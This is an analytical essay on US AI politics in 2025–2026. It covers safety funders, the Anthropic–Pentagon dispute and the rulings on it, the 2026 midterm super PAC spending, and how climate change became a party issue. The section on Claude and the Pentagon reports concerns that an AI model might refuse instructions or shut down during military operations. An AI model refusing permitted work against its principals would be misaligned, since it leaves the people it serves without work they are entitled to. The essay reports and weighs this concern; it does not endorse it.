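Sacks and the three other investors who host the podcast *All-In* with him have granted on the show that existential risk from AI is real. His disagreement with the people he calls doomers is therefore about how likely and how near the danger is, and what the government should do about it. Officials have the same kind of disagreement about earthquakes and pandemics, but they don't label the other side.

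### The donors behind AI safety

The November post relied on Weiss-Blatt's research into who pays for work on AI risk. In her Techdirt article, she used the published grant records of effective altruist organisations to count half a billion dollars spent since 2014 on reducing existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By late 2025 she put the total at more than $1 billion, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). She traced much of the money to a few people, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried.

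The strongest support for Sacks's case is what else these donors funded. Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90 percent of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. In the spring of 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave RAND, a think tank that advises the US government, $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) noted that Matheny had earlier overseen technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's board. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

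A small group of people paid for public warnings about AI and for the work of experts who advise officials on it, and two of them also invested in a company that might gain from the resulting rules. People can find this troubling without believing in a plot. If investors in one drug company had paid for most of the research into the side effects of its competitors' drugs, a regulator would want to know. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reasonably asked journalists to report that two overlapping communities, effective altruists and "rationalists", shape the discussion of AI risk.

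Some campaigners who want more regulation have a suspicion similar to Sacks's. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the harms of automated systems, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that cigarette companies responded to the evidence on smoking in 1953 by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies use a different trick, flooding public debate with possible future dangers. In his account, this benefits AI companies in general, including those that Sacks was trying to protect from regulation.

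Weiss-Blatt's billion-dollar total, which Sacks called "propaganda money", covers efforts to study the risk as well as efforts to publicise it. According to Roytburg, Open Philanthropy has funded technical research on making models behave as intended, including at OpenAI and Anthropic. Research grants like these do not buy much publicity. The total does not separate out spending on advocacy, so it is not enough to judge Sacks's claim.

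The sum is also smaller than it sounds, since a billion dollars over about eleven years is roughly $90 million a year. Leading the Future's network announced more than $140 million in its first eight months, all of it for politics.

Weiss-Blatt describes the network as "a top down one" rather than a grassroots movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister", since Weiss-Blatt's own map lists hundreds of separate university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. Both may be right, because donors can shape a field without giving anyone orders. Groups that share their worries get grants and survive while others close.

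The donors are not all on one political side either. The Future of Life Institute was behind the best-known call to pause AI. According to Weiss-Blatt, nearly 90 percent of its money came from Elon Musk, who went on to become one of Trump's largest donors in the 2024 election.

### Whether the money explains public distrust

Sacks cited the gap between Chinese and American views of AI as evidence that the donors' money had changed public opinion. In China, 83 percent of people thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

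But China and the United States differ in much more than their donors, including who controls the press. The figures come from a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which Stanford University's *AI Index* reprinted in 2025. In the same survey, 40 percent of Canadians and 36 percent of Dutch people expected more good than harm from AI. If donors had turned Americans against AI, that would still not explain why the Dutch like it even less.

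People's reasons for disliking AI also don't fit the theory well. Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. Weiss-Blatt deliberately left grants for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation out of her half-billion figure. If those worries explain most of the distrust, the donors she counted did not pay to spread it.

In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, set off an online panic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. If so, a decade of grants had done little to inform them of this.

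Some of the campaigning that Sacks described exists. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarised an April 2026 Washington Post investigation that found the Future of Life Institute, the British nonprofit ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation were working with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligent AI. At about the same time, Build American AI was paying influencers to spread the opposite message. Either campaign may have changed some minds since 2024, but neither can explain the results of a survey from that year.

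### What a motive can settle

If Open Philanthropy paid for an experiment in which a model helped novices grow a dangerous virus, the funder's fears would be a good reason to ask whether the researchers had left other experiments unpublished or had given the comparison group a fair chance. But if scientists with no connection to the funder repeated the experiment and got the same result, the grant would no longer be a reason to doubt it. Cigarette companies had an obvious motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, but it was the medical evidence that proved them wrong.

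A speaker's motive matters more when nobody else can check the claim. If Amodei says that an unreleased model frightens him, listeners have to take his word for it, and they can fairly consider that his company could gain from new rules. The practical answer is to let outsiders test the model. Sacks's argument supports outside testing more than it supports ignoring the warning, but independent testing is one of the rules that Anthropic's critics call regulatory capture.

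People who want regulation often make the same mistake when they treat anyone who doubts AI risk as bought. Andreessen's firm would gain from light regulation, but he published his manifesto nearly two years before Leading the Future existed, so the super PAC's money cannot have given him his opinions. The candidates it supported in Texas probably agreed with it already. To show that a legislator was bought, a critic would need an example of the legislator changing position after the money arrived. The cost of following fifty different state laws is also the same whether or not the person complaining about it is a donor.

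Sacks has faced such accusations himself. In November 2025 the New York Times examined conflicts between his government role and his business interests. Gizmodo reported that other technology investors, including Andreessen, rushed to defend him. Sacks's firm had already moved to sell its stakes in Meta and Musk's xAI when he became an adviser. If having an interest in the outcome disqualified people from this debate, very few of those who have spent money on it could take part.

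### Claude and the Pentagon

Anthropic was an established military supplier before its dispute with the Pentagon. It had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Its models were the first from a leading laboratory to run on the government's classified networks, according to Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Trump administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

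In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over the terms for using Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough to control weapons on its own and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Neither objection depends on the belief that AI might wipe out humanity.

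The Pentagon had a serious argument that a commander cannot plan around software that might refuse an instruction during an operation, and that the elected president, not a software company, should decide how the country fights. Anthropic could reply that it had stated its limits openly and that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. On that view, the Pentagon was entitled to end the contract, and the main question was whether it could also punish Anthropic.

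In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said officials were threatening to remove Claude from their systems, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company drop its safeguards. He called the last two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They are not quite contradictory, since a supplier can be both essential and unreliable. He also pointed out that the government had previously kept the supply-chain label for foreign adversaries and had never put it on an American company.

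Trump ended the argument the next day, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and blamed "Leftwing nut jobs" at the company, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). In the same post, he called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences (Business Today, 2026). Shortly after the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reported that the Pentagon still had six months to phase out Claude, because few other AI companies could work in classified settings.

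This language was not new inside the administration. The Wall Street Journal had reported that officials close to Sacks looked into whether Claude was "woke", and that Sacks held the company's hiring of former Biden officials against it. But Trump has a far larger audience, and a Republican who had never heard of Anthropic could come away from one post believing that an AI company with safety limits was a left-wing opponent of the military. The post was a clear elite cue, and campaign spending played no part in it. Anthropic had announced its gift to Public First two weeks earlier, but Trump's complaint was about the armed forces.

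Trump's words could affect how people judge later evidence. If Anthropic reported next year that a model had helped testers design a weapon, some of his supporters would already have a reason to disbelieve the report. But Trump did not say that AI was safe, and a voter could agree with him about the Pentagon and still fear the technology.

### Two courts, two answers

The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Hegseth had also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Because he had relied on two different laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

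| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | A law on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First order | March 2026: blocked the designation | April 2026: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
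| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |

In March, Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon's records cited Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the supply chain risk designation. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

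Four weeks later the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had good reason to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The court rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

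The courts applied different laws, so they could reach different results on the designations without contradicting each other, but they do conflict on retaliation. The judges did not divide strictly by the party of the president who appointed them. Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but Henderson, a Republican appointee, sided with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The notice argument has some force, since the government called the matter urgent but gave itself six months to stop using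 the product. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a prediction on. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

In the meantime, the Pentagon has stopped using Claude, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately after the ban. Other companies could conclude that publicly limiting the use of their models is expensive. In March, Lin cited warnings that the government's actions would discourage open discussion of AI safety. A laboratory with alarming test results would then have a reason to withhold them, and legislators would have less evidence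 to debate.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that laboratories should develop their most advanced models more slowly. An hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman agreed that afternoon, and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

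Sacks replied the same night. He and other investors objected that Chinese labs would catch up. Amodei had acknowledged this problem in the essay, and his answer was that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. Sacks also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop".

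The request was a fair test of whether they meant it, although a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. Anthropic did some of what he asked, postponing some releases and delaying the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The delay was short, and outsiders cannot tell what the company lost by it. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. According to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI executives as a political liability by late October.

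In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block a training run or a release. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help build the next one. Sacks, who by then had left his White House post and was co-chairing the president's council on science and technology, again called the plan regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and reports his objection that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

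Audits and paperwork fit Sacks's description, but the waiting period does not, because it would apply to the companies with the strongest models and give their competitors two or three months to catch up. His point about small custom models depends on which models a law would cover, and Anthropic has said that its proposals apply only to the most advanced. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. That reply partly supports Sacks's argument, because legislators who accept it might well extend the rules to the companies he wants to protect.

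The support that Altman, Hassabis and Musk gave Amodei in September does little to refute the charge of regulatory capture, since all the leading companies would have reason to welcome rules that shut out newcomers. Their support is much harder to reconcile with Trump's description of Anthropic as a company of left-wing radicals, because Musk had spent more than almost anyone to put Trump back in the White House.

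## What the money achieved in the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. AI super PACs had spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

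Republicans did very badly overall, which makes it hard to tell what effect the AI money had. The results seemed to support Altman's claim a month earlier that the money was not working.

### Separating AI money from cryptocurrency money

The most widely quoted totals combine crypto and AI spending. Molly White, who tracks both industries, counted $250 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). By the morning after the election, the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known winner. Their super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

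Most of this was cryptocurrency money. Crypto committees spent about $170 million on the midterms, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. More than $64 million of the crypto money went to the losing side of the Ohio Senate race, so all other spending on losing sides came to less than $11 million. Crypto must also account for most of the losses in the Illinois primaries in March, where Fortune (2026) wrote that the two industries "spent big and lost often", because Leading the Future had lost only one primary by the end of June.

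| Amount | What it counts (AI money only) |
|---|---|
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, whole cycle |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs' independent expenditures, as of 6 November |
| $27.9 million | The part of the $72.3 million from groups that want light regulation |
| $44.4 million | The part of the $72.3 million from groups that want stricter rules |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
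| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election only |

The $72.3 million and its two parts come from Transformer's tracker, which *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) used for its guide to the groups that spend money on AI policy. The two totals probably differ because the trackers include different committees. Neither tracker covers state races or nonprofit ads that don't ask for a vote.

Groups that want stricter AI rules spent about $1.60 for every dollar their opponents spent. Leading the Future raised more than Public First's super PACs but left a good deal unspent, and newer committees such as the Guardrails Alliance joined the pro-regulation side during the year. Calling November the public's victory over heavy industry spending is therefore much more accurate for cryptocurrency in Ohio than for AI.

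Most of the AI money had been spent by the summer. In late October Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that wants tighter campaign finance rules, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article by two campaigners in *In These Times*, attributed Leading the Future's retreat to a fear that its support would hurt candidates. The campaigners are hardly neutral, but their explanation fits the fact that the network had $20 million left over and so had not run out of money. It may also have been saving for 2028, as it now says.

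By autumn the spending was more partisan than it had looked in the Texas primaries. In late October, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put the industry side's spending at $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

### Who won and who lost

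The table lists some of the general-election candidates whom AI committees supported, with the amounts where they are known.

| Candidate | Race | Main AI support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Lost |
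| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | Won |
| Mike Rogers (R) | Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, about $1 million | Lost |
| Susan Collins (R) | Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Lost |
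| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI and supports Republicans. It is separate from Leading the Future.

Reported spending on Graham ranges from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Gage took the lowest figure from the FEC record and the highest from the press. White's figure, nearly $4.1 million, covers both Graham's primary runoff and the general election, so some of the money journalists called a general-election bet probably helped her win the nomination.

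Gage counts three competitive general-election races that Leading the Future entered, those of Graham, Flint and Buckhout, and concludes that it lost all of them. The conclusion depends on leaving out Florida's 25th District, which she lists separately from the network's safe seats. Moskowitz won there with Leading the Future's support against Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First supported. It was a rare general-election contest in which the two networks backed opposing candidates.

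Public First nonetheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Brad Carson, one of its founders, told Politico that "we showed our might". The Democrats it supported did well, including Rutinel, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. Singer, Marques and two of the Republicans it had helped in the Texas primaries, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer, all lost. De La Cruz was one of only two candidates in the country to receive more than $1 million from groups sceptical of AI. His defeat showed that Public First's money, like the industry's in Graham's race, could not guarantee a win.

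Two committees that mainly attack candidates could claim a perfect record. Tomorrow Together, co-led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, opposed six Republicans, and all six lost. The Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates in the general election, all of whom lost. Gage scores this as 11 for 11, but both committees opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they opposed ten people in total. Nine were Republicans. The other was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom both Fairshake and Leading the Future had supported. He lost to a more progressive candidate, so a swing towards the Democrats cannot explain his defeat.

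Groups on both sides said they would carry on. Leading the Future said that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". The Guardrails Alliance said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic".

### How a 92 percent win rate can mislead

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, broke down the same record by how close the races were.

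| What is counted | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All races, by Fairshake's own count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races, including primaries | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general-election races | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Money spent | About half of $154.5 million | About 50% |

White's tracker counts a race as competitive if independent raters call it a toss-up or say it leans towards one side (*Election results*). Her two main groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, which differs slightly from Fairshake's own count, but the gap is too small to matter here.

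A committee can reach such a rate without influencing anyone. Suppose its advertisements have no effect, and it spends on 74 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and 18 who each have an even chance. It should expect about 72 wins from the first group and nine from the second, for a total of 81 wins in 92 races, or 88 percent. Fairshake's 92 percent is only slightly higher, and its ten wins in the competitive races are one more than the expected nine.

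Counting races also gives a $200,000 gift to a safe incumbent the same weight as $64 million in Ohio. Fairshake spent $58.6 million on the three competitive general-election races it lost, where it backed Husted in Ohio, Bill Huizenga in Michigan and Bryan Steil in Wisconsin. It won one, in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million opposing Dan Osborn, an independent running against Ricketts.

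Political groups were backing likely winners before this election. In 2024, 27 of the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, had at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and 32 were incumbents. The AI networks' primary records should be discounted for the same reason. By the end of June, Leading the Future had won nearly all of its primaries, and CNBC reported that Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. The two networks could not both have been persuasive enough to produce these results, but both could have been good at choosing candidates who were already likely to win.

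Ohio also shows why Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024, Fairshake's most famous victory, was weak evidence that its spending decides elections. In 2026 the industry spent 50% more than it had in 2024 to keep him from returning to the Senate, and he won. The obvious difference is that the country swung towards the Republicans in 2024 and against them in 2026.

### The Democratic wave and the vote on data centres

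By the morning after the election, Democrats had taken at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, and had won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Later counts put the House gains above 40 seats. Other kinds of political spending failed too. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, according to *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026). These losses can all be explained without AI.

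In one poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Even larger shares named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, so Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, considered it unclear how strongly AI had affected the results. Their caution is more credible because they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would gain from a claim that AI had decided the election. Voters can also call many issues crucial at once, and because the poll combined AI with data centres, its results do not show whether voters feared a catastrophe or a higher electricity bill. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, similarly wrote that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local contests and ballot measures.

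The ballot measures are the exception because each dealt with a single subject. Voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had about half of the measures. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans, and four other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. In a state poll the month before, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

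These votes are strong evidence that people do not want data centres nearby, but they reveal little about views on catastrophic AI risk, since the usual complaints concern water, electricity, noise and land. Someone in Piqua might vote for a ban and still think rogue AI is nonsense. The 40 out of 41 result also probably overstates the opposition elsewhere, because these communities chose to hold votes, often because residents were already angry about a proposed site.

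Winning Democrats picked up the subject quickly. "I do not work for data centers," Brown said in his victory speech. Andrews promised that local people would make decisions about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies in Washington, D.C." *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) includes both remarks. The In These Times article claimed that two Pennsylvania Republicans, Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan, lost partly because they supported AI and data centres. That may be true, but so many Republicans lost that evening that showing it would require comparing these two with similar Republicans who had kept quiet about data centres, which the article does not do.

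The super PACs' advertisements often concerned immigration or health care, according to Political Bytes (2026), a news summary site. Voters who rejected the candidate in one of those advertisements were therefore not rejecting an argument about AI.

### Why results cannot measure the effect of advertising

Measuring the effect of the $4.8 million spent in South Carolina requires knowing how Graham would have done without it. If the advertisements gained her two points while the national swing cost her ten, she would lose even though the advertisements worked. A committee that gives $500,000 to an incumbent in a safe seat who wins by 30 points can claim a win, but the money may have changed nothing. Spending therefore looks more effective than it is when donors choose likely winners, and less effective when they rush to help struggling candidates.

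Spending by both sides also makes it harder to tell what the money achieved. In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Buckhout win the Republican primary, and the Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her. She lost to the incumbent, Don Davis. The Guardrails Alliance's advertisements, the swing to the Democrats and Davis's popularity could each explain her defeat, and one result is not enough to separate their effects.

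Political scientists get around this problem by finding voters who differ only in the advertising they saw. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign. The campaign bought about $2 million of advertising, and the researchers chose at random where and when much of it ran. Support for Perry rose noticeably where the ads appeared, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. A committee that spends early may therefore gain little from it on election day.

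*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared neighbouring counties that received different advertising because they were in different television markets. Advertising affected results at every level between 2000 and 2018, but much more in contests for lower offices than in presidential ones. Voters know less about candidates for the House or state treasurer, so a commercial adds more to what they know.

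Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reported less encouraging results for campaigns. They combined 49 field experiments, mostly on letters, phone calls and visits, and found an average effect of zero on vote choice in general elections. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Kalla and Broockman had few experiments on television.

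This research suggests that AI money had its best chance of changing results in primaries, where the networks spent most of it. The crypto industry's record is consistent with this. Its committees put $48.5 million into competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that backed winners, a much larger share than in November. Some of the difference could come from the committees choosing stronger candidates.

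### What donors get from legislators

A committee can back losing candidates and still influence Congress through the members it helped. Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat in a safe New York seat, received more than $2.8 million in support from crypto and AI super PACs, nearly all of it during his primary. He would almost certainly have won in November without their help, but he now knows which groups supported him.

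Researchers have mostly not found evidence that donations change how members of Congress vote. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes. In roughly three quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push members away from what the donors wanted. Members' own views, party and constituents explained their votes much better. The paper also pointed out that if companies could buy policy worth billions with contributions, they would spend far more than they do.

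There is better evidence that donors get meetings. In an experiment for *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the attendees had given money to campaigns, but the organisation disclosed this only to some offices, chosen at random. Those offices made a member of Congress or a senior aide available three to four times as often as the others.

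Neither finding applies directly to AI super PACs. The studies of votes mostly concern capped contributions made before 2010, and a promise of $5,000 is a much smaller inducement than a threat to spend $8 million. The meetings experiment measured who got meetings and did not track any effect on legislation. But access could matter more for AI than for most subjects. Few members of Congress can judge for themselves whether a laboratory's test of a dangerous model was sound, so it matters whose expert explains the test to them first.

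### Fear, persuasion and party cues after the vote

The November results bear mostly on one of the three ways money might change how people receive evidence about AI, which is by making legislators afraid. That fear depends on how powerful the money seems, and statistics like Fairshake's 92 percent make it seem more so. White argues that much of these committees' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that the November results badly damaged it. A state legislator who watched Bores lose in June can now also look at Wiener, who wrote California's law and is going to Congress. But Wiener ran in San Francisco, so his win is less reassuring to a Republican in a conservative district.

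The election may even have shifted the fear to members who have supported the AI industry. They saw Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance defeat, or appear to defeat, every candidate the two committees opposed. If Republicans believe that these committees caused the losses, they may become more cautious about data centres and preemption, whether or not they are right. But members of Congress know what a wave election looks like, and many will attribute the losses to the wave.

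The election provided almost no evidence about whether advertising can persuade voters that AI is safe, because so few of the advertisements tried to. One that did discuss AI shows how money can be used to link the issue to party. Alliance for a Better Future spent $81,000 in Kansas on an advertisement that supported Senator Roger Marshall and promoted AI. It warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, two of the best-known figures on the left, would try to regulate AI "for their benefit". Marshall lost, but the sum was small and the swing large, so his defeat does not show that such a message fails with Republican voters.

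The elections affect who will be in Congress to signal to voters where each party stands on AI risk. Only surveys of Republicans and Democrats can show whether voters have learned to see it as a party matter. Newsweek had scored every member's record on AI from one (most sceptical) to five (most favourable). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, though Rouhandeh found the parties mixed on AI as a whole. Public First had tried to build support in both parties, but the best-known new members it backed are Democrats. With Mealer and De La Cruz defeated, a Republican who wants to act on a laboratory's warning will have fewer colleagues whom Public First's network helped elect.

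## How climate change became a party question in the United States

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 to tell President Clinton not to sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In 2010 a Republican congressman who had said that global warming was real and proposed a carbon tax lost his primary by more than 40 points. Politicians split by party before most voters did, and researchers still disagree about how much of the split fossil fuel money caused.

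### When the parties were close

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored the 1997 resolution. Byrd thought people were probably warming the planet and Hagel doubted it, but the resolution dealt with cost and fairness, so both could vote for it. The 95-0 vote is therefore weak evidence of senators' views on the science, just as the 99-1 vote of 2025 is weak evidence of their views on AI catastrophe. The 1997 vote does show that opposing a climate treaty was not yet a distinctly Republican position. The Clinton administration signed the treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate for approval.

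*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) traces the conservative campaign against climate science to the early 1990s, when conservative think tanks, some with oil and coal money, started to dispute the evidence for warming. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders promoted the few scientists who agreed with the think tanks.

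Other Republicans proposed laws to cut emissions. In 2003 Senator John McCain of Arizona and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, brought a cap-and-trade bill to a vote. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The first President Bush had signed a law that used the method against acid rain. McCain's bill failed by 43 to 55, with six Republicans in favour and ten Democrats against, and a second version failed by 38 to 60 in 2005. He still supported cap and trade when he ran for president in 2008. That April Newt Gingrich, who had led the Republican takeover of the House in 1994, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a television advertisement for a group founded by Al Gore. They said they disagreed about many things but agreed that the country had to act on climate change.

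### From the Luntz memo to Bob Inglis

In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz wrote a memo advising Republicans on how to talk about the environment. He warned that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to believe the science was settled, so Republicans should "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". He recommended this even though he admitted in the same memo that the scientific debate was closing against his side. He also preferred the phrase "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". In 2019 he told a group of senators that he had been wrong.

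The memo is famous, but it's hard to show that it changed much by itself. President George W. Bush had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who thought the effects of global warming had begun was 47 percent in March 2002 and 46 percent five years later.

In 2008 Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group founded by the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, began asking politicians to sign a pledge to oppose any climate legislation that brought a net increase in government revenue. The pledge didn't mention science, so a politician could sign it and still accept that people were warming the planet. Of the 85 Republicans who entered the House after the 2010 elections, 76 had signed. Each signature was a public promise that the group could hold a legislator to, and this was a cheaper way to apply pressure than an advertising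 campaign.

In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. The Senate never voted on it. In 2010 McCain, who faced a primary challenger, did not back the Senate's own version.

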